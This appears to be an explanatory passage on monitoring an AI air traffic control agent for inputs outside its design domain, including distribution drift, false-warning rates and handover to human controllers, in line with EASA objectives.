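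Even a well-supported claim applies only within its context, so someone has to notice when the traffic no longer fits that context. Under EASA's objective EXP-05, the system should check that both the range and the distribution of its inputs stay within the design domain.

A range check covers the current situation, but the monitor can also use flight plans to warn a controller before traffic builds up. For example, it can give a warning if developers tested an agent with up to 18 aircraft and flight plans show that 20 will be in the sector in 15 minutes. The monitor has to check combinations of conditions as well as single ones, or it would miss cases such as the busy eastbound traffic in the earlier grid.

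A distribution check looks at many situations together. Suppose 10% of training days had a strong eastbound flow, but nine of the last 30 days did. Each day is within the range of the training data, but if days were independent and the rate were still 10%, nine or more such days in 30 would occur only about 0.2% of the time. The developers should then check how well the agent performed on those days and consider retraining it. The agent cannot adapt by itself, because EASA does not currently accept systems that keep learning in service.

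False warnings limit how sensitive the monitor can be. If it wrongly warns in 1% of half-hours, a sector that is open 24 hours a day will have about 175 false warnings a year, and controllers may start to ignore them.

Held-out scenarios are a good way to test the monitor. Suppose an agent that has not trained on winter traffic would mishandle 50 of 500 winter half-hours. The monitor warns in time in 45 of those 50, but also warns in 90 of the 450 that the agent would have handled well. If a person takes over after every warning, the agent controls the remaining 365 half-hours and mishandles five. Its failure rate falls from 10% to 1.4%, but people have to control 27% of the half-hours. Developers should report both figures and set the monitor's threshold on scenarios outside the test set.

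Some changes do not affect the inputs the monitor checks. If pilots begin to respond more slowly, the flight plans, wind and number of aircraft still look normal. EASA therefore also asks for checks on the system's performance (EXP-06) and its confidence in its outputs (EXP-07). An air traffic monitor could compare each aircraft's position two minutes after a clearance with the position the simulator predicted.

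A warning is useful only if the human controller has time to understand the traffic before acting. A fail-safe agent provides that time. If the agent was instead relying on a turn it had not yet issued, the controller takes over a developing conflict in untested conditions.
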